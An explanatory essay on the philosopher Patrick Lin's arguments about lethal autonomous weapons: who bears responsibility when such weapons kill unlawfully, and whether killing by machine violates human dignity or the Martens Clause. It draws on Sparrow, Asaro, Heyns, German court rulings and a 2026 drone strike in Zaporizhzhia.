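# Patrick Lin on lethal autonomous weapons

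## What is the dispute over autonomous weapons, and what part has Patrick Lin played in it?

Lethal autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision. Critics call them killer robots. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued since the 2000s about whether an army may use such weapons at all. Since 2014, states have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), co-wrote a report on military robots for the US Navy in 2008 and spoke at the Geneva talks in April 2015.

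Most armed drones fall outside the definition because a person pilots them from a distance and decides when to fire. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, drew the line at that decision (CNAS, 2015). The Predator, the best-known armed drone of the 2000s, had some autonomy, but not over the attack. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, their report for the Navy, that it could navigate to a set of coordinates alone, while an operator in Nevada or Germany made the final decision to release its missiles.

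The US Navy's Phalanx gun comes much closer. It is a rapid-fire 20mm gun mounted on a ship's deck to shoot down missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. Its radars find and track incoming objects, its computer evaluates the threat, and the system aims, fires and checks whether the shots hit. In automatic mode, nobody approves the shot. Lin and colleagues suggested two ways to defend this. The first is that Phalanx is a last resort against an imminent threat, perhaps a missile arriving in the dark, so the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. The second is that software might satisfy the military demand for "eyes on target", which means that someone must see what a weapon is about to hit. They argued that perhaps a human need not do this if engineers have built and thoroughly tested software that identifies the target. The second defence is much broader because, if sound, it covers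 any machine whose target recognition has passed enough tests, including one that targets people.

A weapon of that kind existed in 2008. Samsung had developed a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, for the South Korean army to use in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. A soldier can fire it or leave it in a fully automatic mode. The army presumes that anyone who enters the zone is an enemy, so the gun doesn't have to distinguish enemies from other people, which is the hardest task a soldier has.

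### The rules a machine would have to follow

That task comes from the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, which govern conduct in armed conflict. Most of the debate is about two of these laws.

Distinction, which Lin and colleagues call discrimination, is the rule that attackers must tell combatants from civilians and aim only at combatants. It forbids killing civilians intentionally, but not every attack in which civilians die, since no war yet fought could have met that standard. Even perfect recognition of uniforms and rifles would not be enough for a machine to follow the rule, because soldiers who have surrendered or are too wounded to fight are also protected, and many insurgents wear no uniform.

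Proportionality is the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. The 2008 report uses the word for a related idea, that an army should use no more force than its goal requires. In its example, an army may use artillery against enemy troops on a hillside, but not a nuclear weapon that destroys everything for miles around. The report discusses the weighing of civilian deaths elsewhere, and there it identifies a difficulty for programmers. The law gives no figure for deciding, for example, whether an army may kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians die as well. A human commander uses judgement, but a robot may need a number, and nobody has agreed on one.

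Meaningful human control is a newer, disputed standard under which people, and not machines alone, must control each use of force. No treaty contains it. Wareham (2015) writes in *Report on Activities*, her account of the 2015 Geneva meeting for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, that 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate took an interest in the idea. The French delegation found it "too vague", and the Americans preferred to talk about "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Campaign considers a requirement for meaningful human control equivalent to a ban on autonomous weapons, stated as a duty rather than a prohibition.

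Whether they amount to the same thing depends on what counts as control. A ship's crew decides to put Phalanx in automatic mode, knows roughly what it will shoot at, and can presumably switch it off, but no one approves each shot. Someone can accept the standard and keep the gun only if they think this level of supervision is enough. Much of the support for the phrase in 2015 probably came from states that had not yet had to choose between this view of control and one that requires a person to approve each shot.

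### Two poles, and no treaty

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believes that engineers could build robots that obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, wants states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before armies come to rely on them.

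Governments took a range of positions between these extremes. Wareham reports that Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their support for a ban in April 2015, and that Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them. Only the United States and Israel said explicitly that they were keeping the option of acquiring such weapons. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans to acquire them but did not support a ban.

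More than eleven years later there is still no treaty. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the two countries whittled down the text until, in the early hours of the last night, Russia rejected even the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal force open. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the convention's 128 countries will continue talks until 2028.

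### The 2008 report

Lin began working on the subject when the field was much smaller. The US Office of Naval Research funded the 2008 report through two awards. The report is dated 20 December 2008, and Lin's group at Cal Poly released it the following February. The group had reason to think the subject needed attention. Congress had told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and his colleagues noted that the Pentagon's long-range plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics". In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon had malfunctioned in South Africa and killed nine of the army's own soldiers.

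The report is broad and, by its own description, preliminary. It surveys the robots then in service and compares ways to program a machine to behave morally, through rules, learning, or a mixture of the two. It covers the laws of war and legal liability, offers a framework for deciding which risks are acceptable, and ends with a long list of open problems. It focuses throughout on lethal uses. Its stated purpose was "not to encumber research on autonomous military robotics" but to guide it responsibly. That is a reasonable aim for advice a navy is paying for, though it assumes the research will continue.

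The report's views are also not Lin's alone. He wrote it with George Bekey, a roboticist who founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California, and Keith Abney, who worked with him in Cal Poly's philosophy department. The press release, Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), also names Colin Allen, Peter Asaro and Wendell Wallach as consultants. The three thank Arkin in the catalogue of problems, and in the chapter on law and responsibility they thank Asaro for his contribution to the discussion. What that chapter says about legal liability therefore may not reflect Lin's views alone.

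Lin and his co-authors define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. A landmine is not a robot under this definition, because a switch that closes under a person's weight is not thinking. If it were, a tripwire would be a robot too. A remote-controlled toy car is not a robot either, because the child makes all the decisions. Phalanx qualifies, and so does the Predator, because of its navigation.

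Lin and his co-authors define autonomy in a machine as the capacity to operate in the real world without external control, once activated, for extended periods and in at least some areas of operation. One objection is that programmers control a machine from outside by writing its software, which would mean that no machine could ever be autonomous. Lin and his co-authors therefore stipulate that programmers and designers are not part of the chain of control. A robot can then count as autonomous even if its program fixes in advance what it will do in every situation. The definition does not require free will, and they also set aside moral responsibility, personhood and the question of whether machines can really think.

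Lin and colleagues considered a rival account of autonomy from the defence researcher Patrick Hew, who measured it by how long a system runs before it checks back with a human. By that measure a landmine has infinite autonomy, since it never checks back. They thought this measure was irrelevant to ethics, where the problems come from machines making choices that nobody foresaw.

The thin definition lets the authors ask whether a robot could follow the laws of war without first settling whether it has a mind, but it is unclear in places. A robot must "think", in a sense they call deliberative and non-mechanical, yet they decline to ask whether machines can think, and in an appendix they fall back on "an appearance of deliberative thought". They are also inconsistent about landmines. In the chapter on existing robots they allow that a mine may be autonomous, though not a robot, but in the appendix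 they find it incoherent to call a mine autonomous.

Two other features matter more for the later debate. Because a Predator counts as a robot, the report covers more than lethal autonomous weapons, and its claims about "military robots" may not be about machines that decide to kill. Leaving the programmer out of the definition of control also does not absolve the programmer of responsibility. The authors separate moral from legal responsibility when they define autonomy, and they return to legal responsibility at length. They needed to do so because Robert Sparrow had argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon did.

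### Geneva, April 2015

By 2015 the discussion had moved from research reports to diplomacy. On 13–17 April, states met in Geneva for their second meeting on autonomous weapons under the convention. Ninety countries took part, and 30 invited speakers opened the sessions. It was an informal meeting of experts, so delegates could question specialists and state their views but could not negotiate. The chair, German ambassador Michael Biontino, would write up the week in his personal capacity, and states would decide in November whether to continue.

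Lin was one of them. Biontino had invited him, he wrote afterwards, to address whether machines that kill without human intervention violate a right to life or the "laws of humanity". The second phrase comes from the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that applies the laws of humanity and the public conscience where no specific treaty rule exists. He spoke on Thursday 16 April, in the first of two sessions on "overarching issues", and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists the three others on the panel:

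- Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, who asked states to consider human rights outside armed conflict as well as in it.
- Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who spoke on the right to life, the right to a remedy and the principle of dignity.
- Karolina Zawieska of the Industrial Research Institute for Automation and Measurements, who looked at the habit of describing machines in human terms.

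Lin appeared alongside Heyns, who had already called for a moratorium in his UN work, and Docherty, whose organisation had co-founded the Campaign and wanted a ban. In *The right to life and the Martens Clause* (2015), Lin, by contrast, treated the principles behind a ban as reasonable but not yet clear enough to support one. In the discussion that followed, the delegate from Ghana called for prohibition, while the Americans suggested that autonomous weapons might be useful in peacekeeping. The session's chair, Marta Maurás of Chile, summed up the question as "not can we do it, but should we do it?"

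Lin was then a member of an expert group on autonomous weapons at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, but he told delegates that his remarks did not necessarily represent the institute's position. The Atlantic published an adapted version of the remarks on 20 April, and Defense One also ran the essay, as *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* In it, Lin explained that he had avoided technical objections because engineers may one day overcome them, for example by building a machine that can tell a combatant with a gun from a civilian with an ice-cream cone. He reasoned that if killing by machine violates human rights, better engineering will not change that.

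### Other writings on military robots

Between the Navy report and Geneva, and since, Lin has written and edited a fair amount on related questions, much of it with the same two colleagues. His university profile, Cal Poly's *Patrick Lin*, includes these:

- "Ethical Blowback from Emerging Technologies", *Journal of Military Ethics*, December 2010.
- "Robot Ethics: Mapping the Issues for a Mechanized World", *Artificial Intelligence*, April 2011.
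- *Robot Ethics*, a collection he edited with Bekey and Abney, January 2012.
- "Ethics, War, and Robots", with Abney and Bekey, 2013.
- *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a collection he edited with Ryan Jenkins and Abney, September 2017.

Lin also briefed the intelligence services in November 2011, at an event hosted by In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital arm. The Atlantic published the briefing in December. In *My CIA briefing on robot ethics*, Lin (2011) observed that people were debating the use of robots on the battlefield but hardly discussing their use in espionage. He asked whether an agency might use a robot to interrogate suspects because a robot, unlike a physician who monitors an interrogation, has no duty to do no harm.

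In November 2015, seven months after his testimony, he organised a workshop on autonomous weapons, cyberweapons and AI at the UN disarmament institute. Much of his recent work concerns outer space and civilian AI, but he still researches the risks of military AI, supported by a US Defense Department grant for 2024–2026.

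## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, has the best-known argument that nobody is responsible. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned. It has registered the surrender and has a reason for killing them anyway, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners or to frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead, and argues that no candidate is suitable. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine does wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible.

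### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow's first premise is that an army can fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. His practical reason is that if courts cannot identify the people behind war crimes, they cannot prosecute anyone, and wars will get worse. He accepts that some deaths in any war are accidents with no culprit, but he rules out weapons that typically leave nobody to answer for the deaths they cause. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, because nobody decides who steps on one.

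Sparrow then considers each party that might be held responsible. It would be fair to blame the programmers if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They may have told the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk. And a machine that learns may act on its experience more than on its original program, so its programmers can neither predict nor control it. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have grown up and left home.

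Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders long-range shelling accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow grants that this may be good enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But an autonomous weapon is supposed to choose its own targets, so the officer's orders influence what it attacks without determining it. Blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon's autonomy increases.

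The machine itself could be held responsible only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe the machine recompense if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. Armies want robots to avoid risking soldiers' lives, and sending these robots instead would put equally important lives at risk.

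Sparrow finds the closest human parallel to autonomous weapons in child soldiers. Children make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but they are too young to be held responsible for what they do. He expects the same to be true of AI weapons for the foreseeable future. An army can still declare the commanding officer responsible, but then it risks punishing him for something he could not control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer.

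Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. Sparrow doubts that armies would keep to it, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can disrupt the link between weapon and operator.

Sparrow's argument depends on how much autonomy a weapon has. He wrote that the weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and he left open when a machine's choices would become its own. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later paper in the same journal, rejects his argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

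### The reply in the 2008 report

Lin and colleagues answer Sparrow in their chapter on acceptable risk. They read him as objecting that nobody can responsibly consent to what an autonomous robot does. Their first reply is an analogy: parents may raise a child for a military career, although the child may later choose another, so why may an army not train a robot for one? Some would object that a child develops free will and a robot does not. Lin and colleagues then offer what they call a simpler solution.

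Lin and his coauthors argue that a military robot has a "slave morality", meaning that all its goals serve whoever commands it and it chooses only the means. It therefore lacks what they call Kantian autonomy, the freedom to set one's own goals, and cannot be to blame for what it does. They distinguish the robot from Nazi soldiers who said they were only following orders, because those soldiers could have disobeyed, even if the punishment would have been harsh, while a properly programmed robot could disobey only by mistake.

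If the robot has no ends of its own, it is a tool, and people are responsible for the tools they choose. The commanding officer chose to deploy it, so he is "rightly to blame" for the crimes that result. But if someone deliberately misprogrammed the robot, or the manufacturer made it badly, and the officer did not know, then the programmer or manufacturer is responsible.

Lin and colleagues also consider robots that learn. They divide the robot's program into its goals and its means of pursuing them, and would let learning change only the means. The goals include the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when it may fire). A robot that could rewrite its goals would take moral responsibility away from the commander, and they think nobody would be justified in building one.

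Much of this argument establishes that the robot is not to blame, which Sparrow already accepted. The important step, from calling the robot a tool to blaming the commander, is essentially the artillery comparison that Sparrow had examined and found inadequate for weapons that choose their own targets. Lin and colleagues do not explain why an officer who chose his tool carefully is to blame for something he could not have foreseen.

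The fixed goals do help with Sparrow's own example, in which an aircraft bombs soldiers whose surrender it has registered. A robot with the laws of war fixed among its goals would not do this, if the programming works. But it could kill the same soldiers by mistake, because recognising a surrender is a means to those goals, and learning may change the means. If months of fighting suicide bombers had taught a robot to treat anyone who approaches with raised arms as a threat, it might fire on a surrendering column even though its goals had not changed. This is like a stray shell in some ways, but an artillery officer knows roughly how far his shells stray. An officer with a learning robot might know how often it makes mistakes without knowing whom it will mistake for an enemy.

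Lin and colleagues think an army may use autonomous robots once extensive testing shows that their mistakes are, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. If an officer waits for those results and the robot then kills unlawfully, they still blame him for the crime, even though he did what they recommend. An officer would deserve blame for using an untested robot or ignoring signs of trouble, but it is hard to see what this one did wrong. The reply shows that he is responsible for taking the risk, not that he is guilty of the killing.

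### Robots that refuse orders

Lin and colleagues also seem to contradict the slave morality, under which a robot cannot intentionally disobey. In the chapter on the laws of war, they say that robots' ability to refuse immoral orders would be "a substantial argument in favor" of using them. In a later example, a commander orders a robot to attack a house known to shelter insurgents. The robot's sensors can see through walls, and they detect many children inside. Because its instructions are to minimise civilian casualties, the robot refuses.

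Both claims can be true if the robot's instructions are ranked, with the laws of war above the officer's orders. A robot that refuses an unlawful order is then following a higher-ranked instruction and still has no ends of its own. The authors probably meant this, since they put the laws of war among the goals that learning must never change.

But the ranking weakens their case for blaming the officer. They said that the robot's goals serve whoever gives it orders, but under the ranking, some of those goals come from its programmers and can override the officer. In the example, the officer believes his order is legitimate, and the robot decides otherwise from information he doesn't have. His order did not determine what the robot did, which is why Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the officer. Lin and his coauthors ask who would be responsible for what happens after a refusal, for instance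 if the insurgents escape and kill someone, but leave the question open.

### Dividing the liability

By the end of the report, Lin and colleagues are less sure that the commander is responsible. Their list of problems includes seven candidates for blame, among them the procurement officer, the President of the United States and the robot itself. They write that an armed force could stipulate that the commanding officer is ultimately responsible, but that this "may oversimplify matters". If poor testing let a design fault through, perhaps the procurement officer or the manufacturer should be responsible.

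In their chapter on law, Lin and colleagues address such cases mostly through civil law, which makes wrongdoers compensate their victims, rather than criminal law, which punishes them. The main legal tool is negligence, a failure to take the care that law or morality requires. A manufacturer may be negligent because it knew of a danger and did not warn its customers, or because it failed to guard against a danger it should have foreseen. The second kind of negligence is harder to prove, and manufacturers often reply that they followed industry standards. Lin and colleagues object that this reply gives no guidance on how engineers should design robots.

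Courts can also divide responsibility, for example by finding one party 10% responsible for a harm and another 90%. With a robot, the harm might result from both bad target-recognition software and a poor camera or weak battery. If a court awards $1 million and each party pays only its share, one owes $100,000 and the other $900,000. Many jurisdictions instead have joint and several liability, which lets the victims collect the whole $1 million from either party. This protects them if the party mostly at fault has no money, but the other party may have to pay far more than its share.

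The South African cannon accident, which killed nine soldiers and wounded 14, shows how responsibility could be divided. Lin and colleagues give no cause for the malfunction, and a court would have to find one first. If the manufacturer knew of a fault and kept quiet, it would be responsible for failing to warn the army. If it did warn the army, and the army used the gun anyway, most of the responsibility would move to the army. A foreseeable software fault combined with poor maintenance might justify a split of 90% and 10%, and under joint and several liability the families could claim the full amount from whichever party was able to pay. This approach is better than always holding the commander responsible, because it doesn't require a single culprit.

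If everyone took proper care and the cannon still fired, no one was negligent. The law could still make the manufacturer or the state compensate the families regardless of fault. But Sparrow was asking whom to try for a war crime, and compensation doesn't settle that. The cannon was also only semi-autonomous and it malfunctioned, whereas the aircraft in his example did not malfunction.

### Assigning someone to answer

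Lin was more cautious in Geneva in 2015. Critics of autonomous weapons treat accountability as one element of human dignity, and he asked whether "just stipulating or assigning a responsible party" would solve that part of the problem. He admitted that this might be unfair to the party chosen, but it would settle who was accountable and give victims someone to seek a remedy from.

Sparrow had considered the same solution in 2007 and also saw that it was unfair. He thought the unfairness was a reason not to use the weapons at all, while Lin set it aside as a further question about justice. Lin's approach works well for compensation, because a state can pay a family without wronging anyone, even if no official was at fault. Punishment is different, because an officer who goes to prison for something he could neither foresee nor prevent is a scapegoat. Sparrow requires that someone can *justly*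 be held responsible for the deaths, and assigning responsibility to a named person doesn't meet that requirement.

Perhaps an officer could agree to the arrangement. Sparrow himself wrote that someone should "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible", and an officer who takes command knowing the rule has in some sense accepted responsibility. But he may not have done so freely, because soldiers generally have no right to refuse their work, according to the 2008 report.

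Official policy has moved partway towards Lin's suggestion. Under NATO's principles for military AI, "clear human responsibility shall apply", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. That wording does not specify which human is responsible, and choosing one is the difficult part.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks that a decade of work has not closed the responsibility gap in any way that takes moral responsibility seriously. She objects that people have concentrated on making AI systems comply with the law, when what is lawful may still be unethical. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects and regard them as human beings, not data points. An officer assigned by regulation might satisfy a court without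 doing any of this. Her criticism of Lin's proposal is fair, but it may apply to much more than AI, since a gun crew shelling a town from 20 kilometres away also has little relation to the people it kills.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians who were running for shelter. In *Faster, not wiser*, the legal scholar Luke Moffett (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets (19), Oleksiy Svirin (41) and Roman Karpiy (48). He calls the attack the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, but adds that the three were not the target.

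Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the details, which The New York Times reported in August. About six drones flew together, without antennas or radio transmissions. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside drones of this type. The computer from the fatal strike held terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. Investigators believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks out a target such as a propane tank. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the one that killed the three.

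In an interview, Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubted that this drone was fully autonomous, because people had decided to launch it, chosen which petrol station to send it to, and made gas cylinders its target. He compared it to the Harpy, an older Israeli weapon that circles until someone switches on an air-defence radar, then crashes into the radar. But he thought it was new for a Russian drone of this kind, using a widely available chip, to have killed civilians. Sparrow wants a ban on autonomous weapons, so he had no obvious reason to downplay the case.

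Lin's 2008 answer fits the strike well. The drone was a tool, and whoever ordered its use chose a weapon that nobody could call back and sent it into a city. Moffett similarly calls an AI system "just a tool". He thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime, and people made that choice. On Moffett's account, the three died because the drone miscalculated its path and exploded near them. If so, the drone's own choice of target did not kill them, and the case resembles a stray shell more than Sparrow's aircraft.

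The commander could hardly invoke the exception for hidden defects, even if he knew nothing of the navigation fault, because he was testing an experimental system on a city. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Lin and colleagues wanted robots to be tested at length in places without people before they came near any civilians.

Others could share the liability. The developers trained the drone to recognise fuel containers, and their superiors presumably approved the trials. Nvidia is a much weaker candidate because its computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Lin's 2015 proposal would let states hold the launching officer or Russia itself responsible instead of dividing the liability. Neither would have much ground to call that unfair.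 The families would still need a court that could make one of them pay compensation.

A drone with more freedom would be a harder case for Lin, such as one that could attack anything of military value in Zaporizhzhia and had learned from earlier raids what to look for. The officer who launched it could more truthfully say that he had not chosen its target. He would probably still be to blame, because it is reckless to release such a weapon over a city. Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only when a weapon kills unlawfully even though the people who built and used it were careful.

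## Does killing by machine violate human dignity or the Martens Clause?

Many critics object to autonomous weapons even when they hit only lawful targets. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* criticizes campaigners who talk mainly about civilians, because their argument suggests that attacking combatants with these weapons is acceptable as long as no civilian is harmed. But the laws of war let soldiers kill enemy soldiers at almost any time, so it is not obvious what right a machine would violate by doing the same.

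In Geneva, Lin began with the right to life. He suggested that in war this means a right not to be killed "arbitrarily, unaccountably, or otherwise inhumanely", and he thought human dignity was a more accurate name for it. People can forfeit the right to life more easily than their dignity. For example, a state that may lawfully execute a prisoner must still do it humanely.

The change of name matters because killing by machine may not always be "arbitrary". In a 2025 report, Human Rights Watch wrote that in armed conflict the rules of distinction and proportionality can determine which killings are arbitrary. A machine that shot only enemy soldiers and harmed no civilians would break neither rule. Heyns (2017), who sat on the same panel as Lin, argues that a killing is also arbitrary if no human has deliberated about it, and that people who may lawfully be killed keep their right to dignity.

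Lin complained that there is little agreement on what dignity is. People lie and commit adultery, which is undignified but legal, and they let airport staff search them like suspects for the sake of security. Sharkey (2018) also found differing accounts of dignity behind the case against killer robots. Lin said critics in this debate take dignity to require accountability, remedy and respect. He thought naming a responsible party might provide accountability and remedy, but that respect was harder to provide.

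### Can a machine respect the people it kills?

Critics argue that killing a human being is one of the most serious decisions anyone can make, and that it requires a kind of reflection machines are incapable of. Human Rights Watch wrote in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) that a machine could understand neither the value of a life nor the significance of its loss.

Lin doubted that respect is a real requirement in war. Few soldiers, he argued, think about an enemy's hopes and fears before they pull the trigger. At most they check that the target is legal, and some act out of hatred or racism. Nobody expects consideration from a bullet or a guided missile, or even from a war dog, which is conscious and thinks more like a human than a machine does. He conceded that soldiers might act for the right reasons, even if they seldom do, while a robot can't act for any reasons at all. He concluded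 that it therefore makes little sense to hold robots to a standard that assumes a capacity they lack. In the version of his remarks that Defense One ran, he called doing so a "category mistake".

Asaro (2012) had already answered the point about soldiers in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* by warning against confusing the allowances people make for soldiers under stress with the standard soldiers should meet. If an army puts a badly trained soldier in front of a list of targets and gives him no time to think, he may do no better than a machine. Asaro thinks this is a failure by the army and not a reason to lower the standard.

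Asaro also replies that a person chooses the target of a laser-guided missile and decides to fire it, so someone has considered the target. He wants to judge the whole system, including the process that leads to the use of force. The category mistake Lin alleges then disappears, because the duty of respect falls on the people who send the machine. If they violate it, they do so by handing over a decision they had no authority to give away. Dogs are a better example for Lin, since no handler controls every bite. But a handler normally sends a dog after a particular person, and an army that released a pack of attack dogs into a town would probably meet much the same objection as one that released robots.

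Lin suggested that people might supply the missing reflection, perhaps the programmers when they design the weapon, or the commanders who deploy it and the politicians who authorise the fighting. He admitted that this would be hard to enforce. Asaro would reject the idea because he requires a considered human decision in every use of force. Heyns asks only that someone deliberate at some point before an attack, not necessarily before each shot. But he thinks that programmers decide too early and too abstractly. He compares them to a legislature that imposes a mandatory death penalty on everyone who meets certain criteria, without letting a judge consider the particular case.

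The comparison fits a weapon that roams for weeks with a list of target types. It fits much less well when an officer has watched a column of tanks for an hour before sending an autonomous weapon against it, because he has considered his targets about as carefully as an artillery officer does.

Heyns's other argument is about mercy. In December 1943 a German fighter pilot, Franz Stigler, came upon a damaged Allied bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Humans sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. Heyns argues that if machines decide, this second barrier to killing disappears, along with a target's hope that the enemy will show some humanity. He grants that in modern war many targets have no real chance to appeal to their attacker's humanity. That concession damages his argument, since soldiers under an artillery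 barrage can't plead with the gunners, and few people think that artillery violates their dignity. An army could also program its robots to leave crippled aircraft alone. This would not be mercy, but the crew would presumably be just as glad to be spared.

All these critics assume, as Lin did, that machines do not understand what killing is. He told delegates in April 2015 that computers "are incapable of understanding or emotions" and that this would not change in the foreseeable future. The essay published days later makes the narrower claim that they cannot understand "our emotions". Both versions predate large language models. A model today can explain in detail what a dead man's family has lost, and it can often tell from a message that the writer is frightened. The essay is out of date if understanding emotions means having these abilities, but it could also mean caring whether someone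 dies. Nobody has shown that any machine cares, though it is harder now to be sure that none ever will. The weapons in use are much simpler than these models, and there is no reason to think the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia understood what a person is.

### Two German rulings

Lin used two cases from Germany to show that it is not absurd to put dignity before security. Article 1 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, makes human dignity inviolable. Article 2 protects the right to life, which the state may limit.

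A 2005 German law allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers were about to use it as a weapon. Germany's constitutional court struck the law down the next year. In Lin's account of the decision, the law had treated the passengers as part of the aircraft. It had also treated them as numbers, because it settled in advance that they would die for the chance of saving more people on the ground.

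The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) supports the first part of this account. The judges rejected the arguments that hostages become part of the weapon and that the state may kill them because they are doomed anyway. Passengers cannot escape or influence what happens to them, and a state that shoots down their plane uses their deaths as a means of saving others.

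The court treated the hijackers differently. They have dignity too, but shooting down a plane carrying only hijackers does not violate it. Because they chose to attack and could turn away or land at any time, making them bear the consequences treats them as responsible people and not as objects. The court voided the law for this case too, but only because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The judges also noted that they were dealing with the use of armed forces "outside of a state of war".

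So the ruling gives combatants little protection. A soldier advancing with a rifle resembles a hijacker far more than a passenger. A conscript asleep in his barracks is harder to classify, because the enemy may kill him for belonging to an army rather than for anything he is doing, and he cannot avert the attack by turning back. The court's reason for thinking that force respects the hijackers' dignity doesn't clearly apply to him. But if this is a problem, it is equally one when a human pilot bombs the barracks. In the airliner case, the court struck down the law even though a government minister would have made the decision.

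Lin's other case was about bugging people's homes. He told delegates that the court had struck down a law allowing it, again because of dignity. But in *1 BvR 2378/98; 1 BvR 1084/99* (2004), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the constitutional amendment that permits such surveillance and found that listening in on a home does not in itself violate dignity. The judges objected only to parts of the code of criminal procedure, which did too little to protect a core of private life, such as intimate conversation with close family. Police who overhear such a conversation must stop listening and destroy the recording, however serious the crime they are investigating.

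The ruling supports Lin's general claim, since the court refused to weigh the protected core against security at all. If killing by machine violated dignity in the same way, an army could not defend it by proving that robots kill fewer civilians. But the ruling does not help decide whether killing by machine violates dignity.

Lin admitted that the parallels with weapons "might not be obvious", but he tried to draw one. He suggested that a robot does not recognise people as people, and may not even recognise objects, because a computer handles only 1s and 0s, and, he said, "Germany already prohibits treating people as numbers". Heyns makes almost the same argument.

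The argument relies on two meanings of "treating people as numbers." In the airliner case, it means adding up lives and sacrificing the smaller group. The other meaning is that a computer stores a soldier's image as 1s and 0s. This doesn't sacrifice anybody, and hospital scanners store images of patients the same way without offending their dignity. Stop Killer Robots makes a more careful version of the argument in *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022). The campaign objects to reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them, but accepts that turning information about people into data is not always a problem.

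The 2004 ruling contains a test that might fit this version. The judges said that a criminal investigation may make someone its object without violating his dignity, unless its methods disregard him as an individual. A critic could say that a machine that kills by category disregards its targets in this way. But the laws of war already permit killing by category. Heyns himself notes that commanders may target enemy fighters as a class and need not show that each one is an immediate threat.

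### What the Martens Clause adds

Lin found the Martens Clause even more elusive than dignity. Its modern wording, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, places civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"*, the Red Cross doctor Robin Coupland (1998) notes that the International Court of Justice recognised the clause as customary law in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The clause therefore has legal force beyond the treaties that contain it, but it doesn't specify which weapons violate the principles of humanity.

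Docherty argued in Human Rights Watch's 2014 *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* that autonomous weapons threaten to breach both halves of the clause. Machines cannot feel compassion, and the prospect of letting them decide who dies shocks the conscience of many people. Docherty cited blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 largely because they feared the weapons would violate the clause.

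Critics also call autonomous weapons *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. Lin's examples of weapons in this category are poison, exploding bullets, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons. He agreed that being hunted by a robot would be creepy, but said the charge needs more than that. He asked why a clean shot from a machine would be undignified if having part of your face blown off by a human being is not. He also warned against thinking of the robot as a person, because that makes it easy to blame a tool for failing to meet a human standard.

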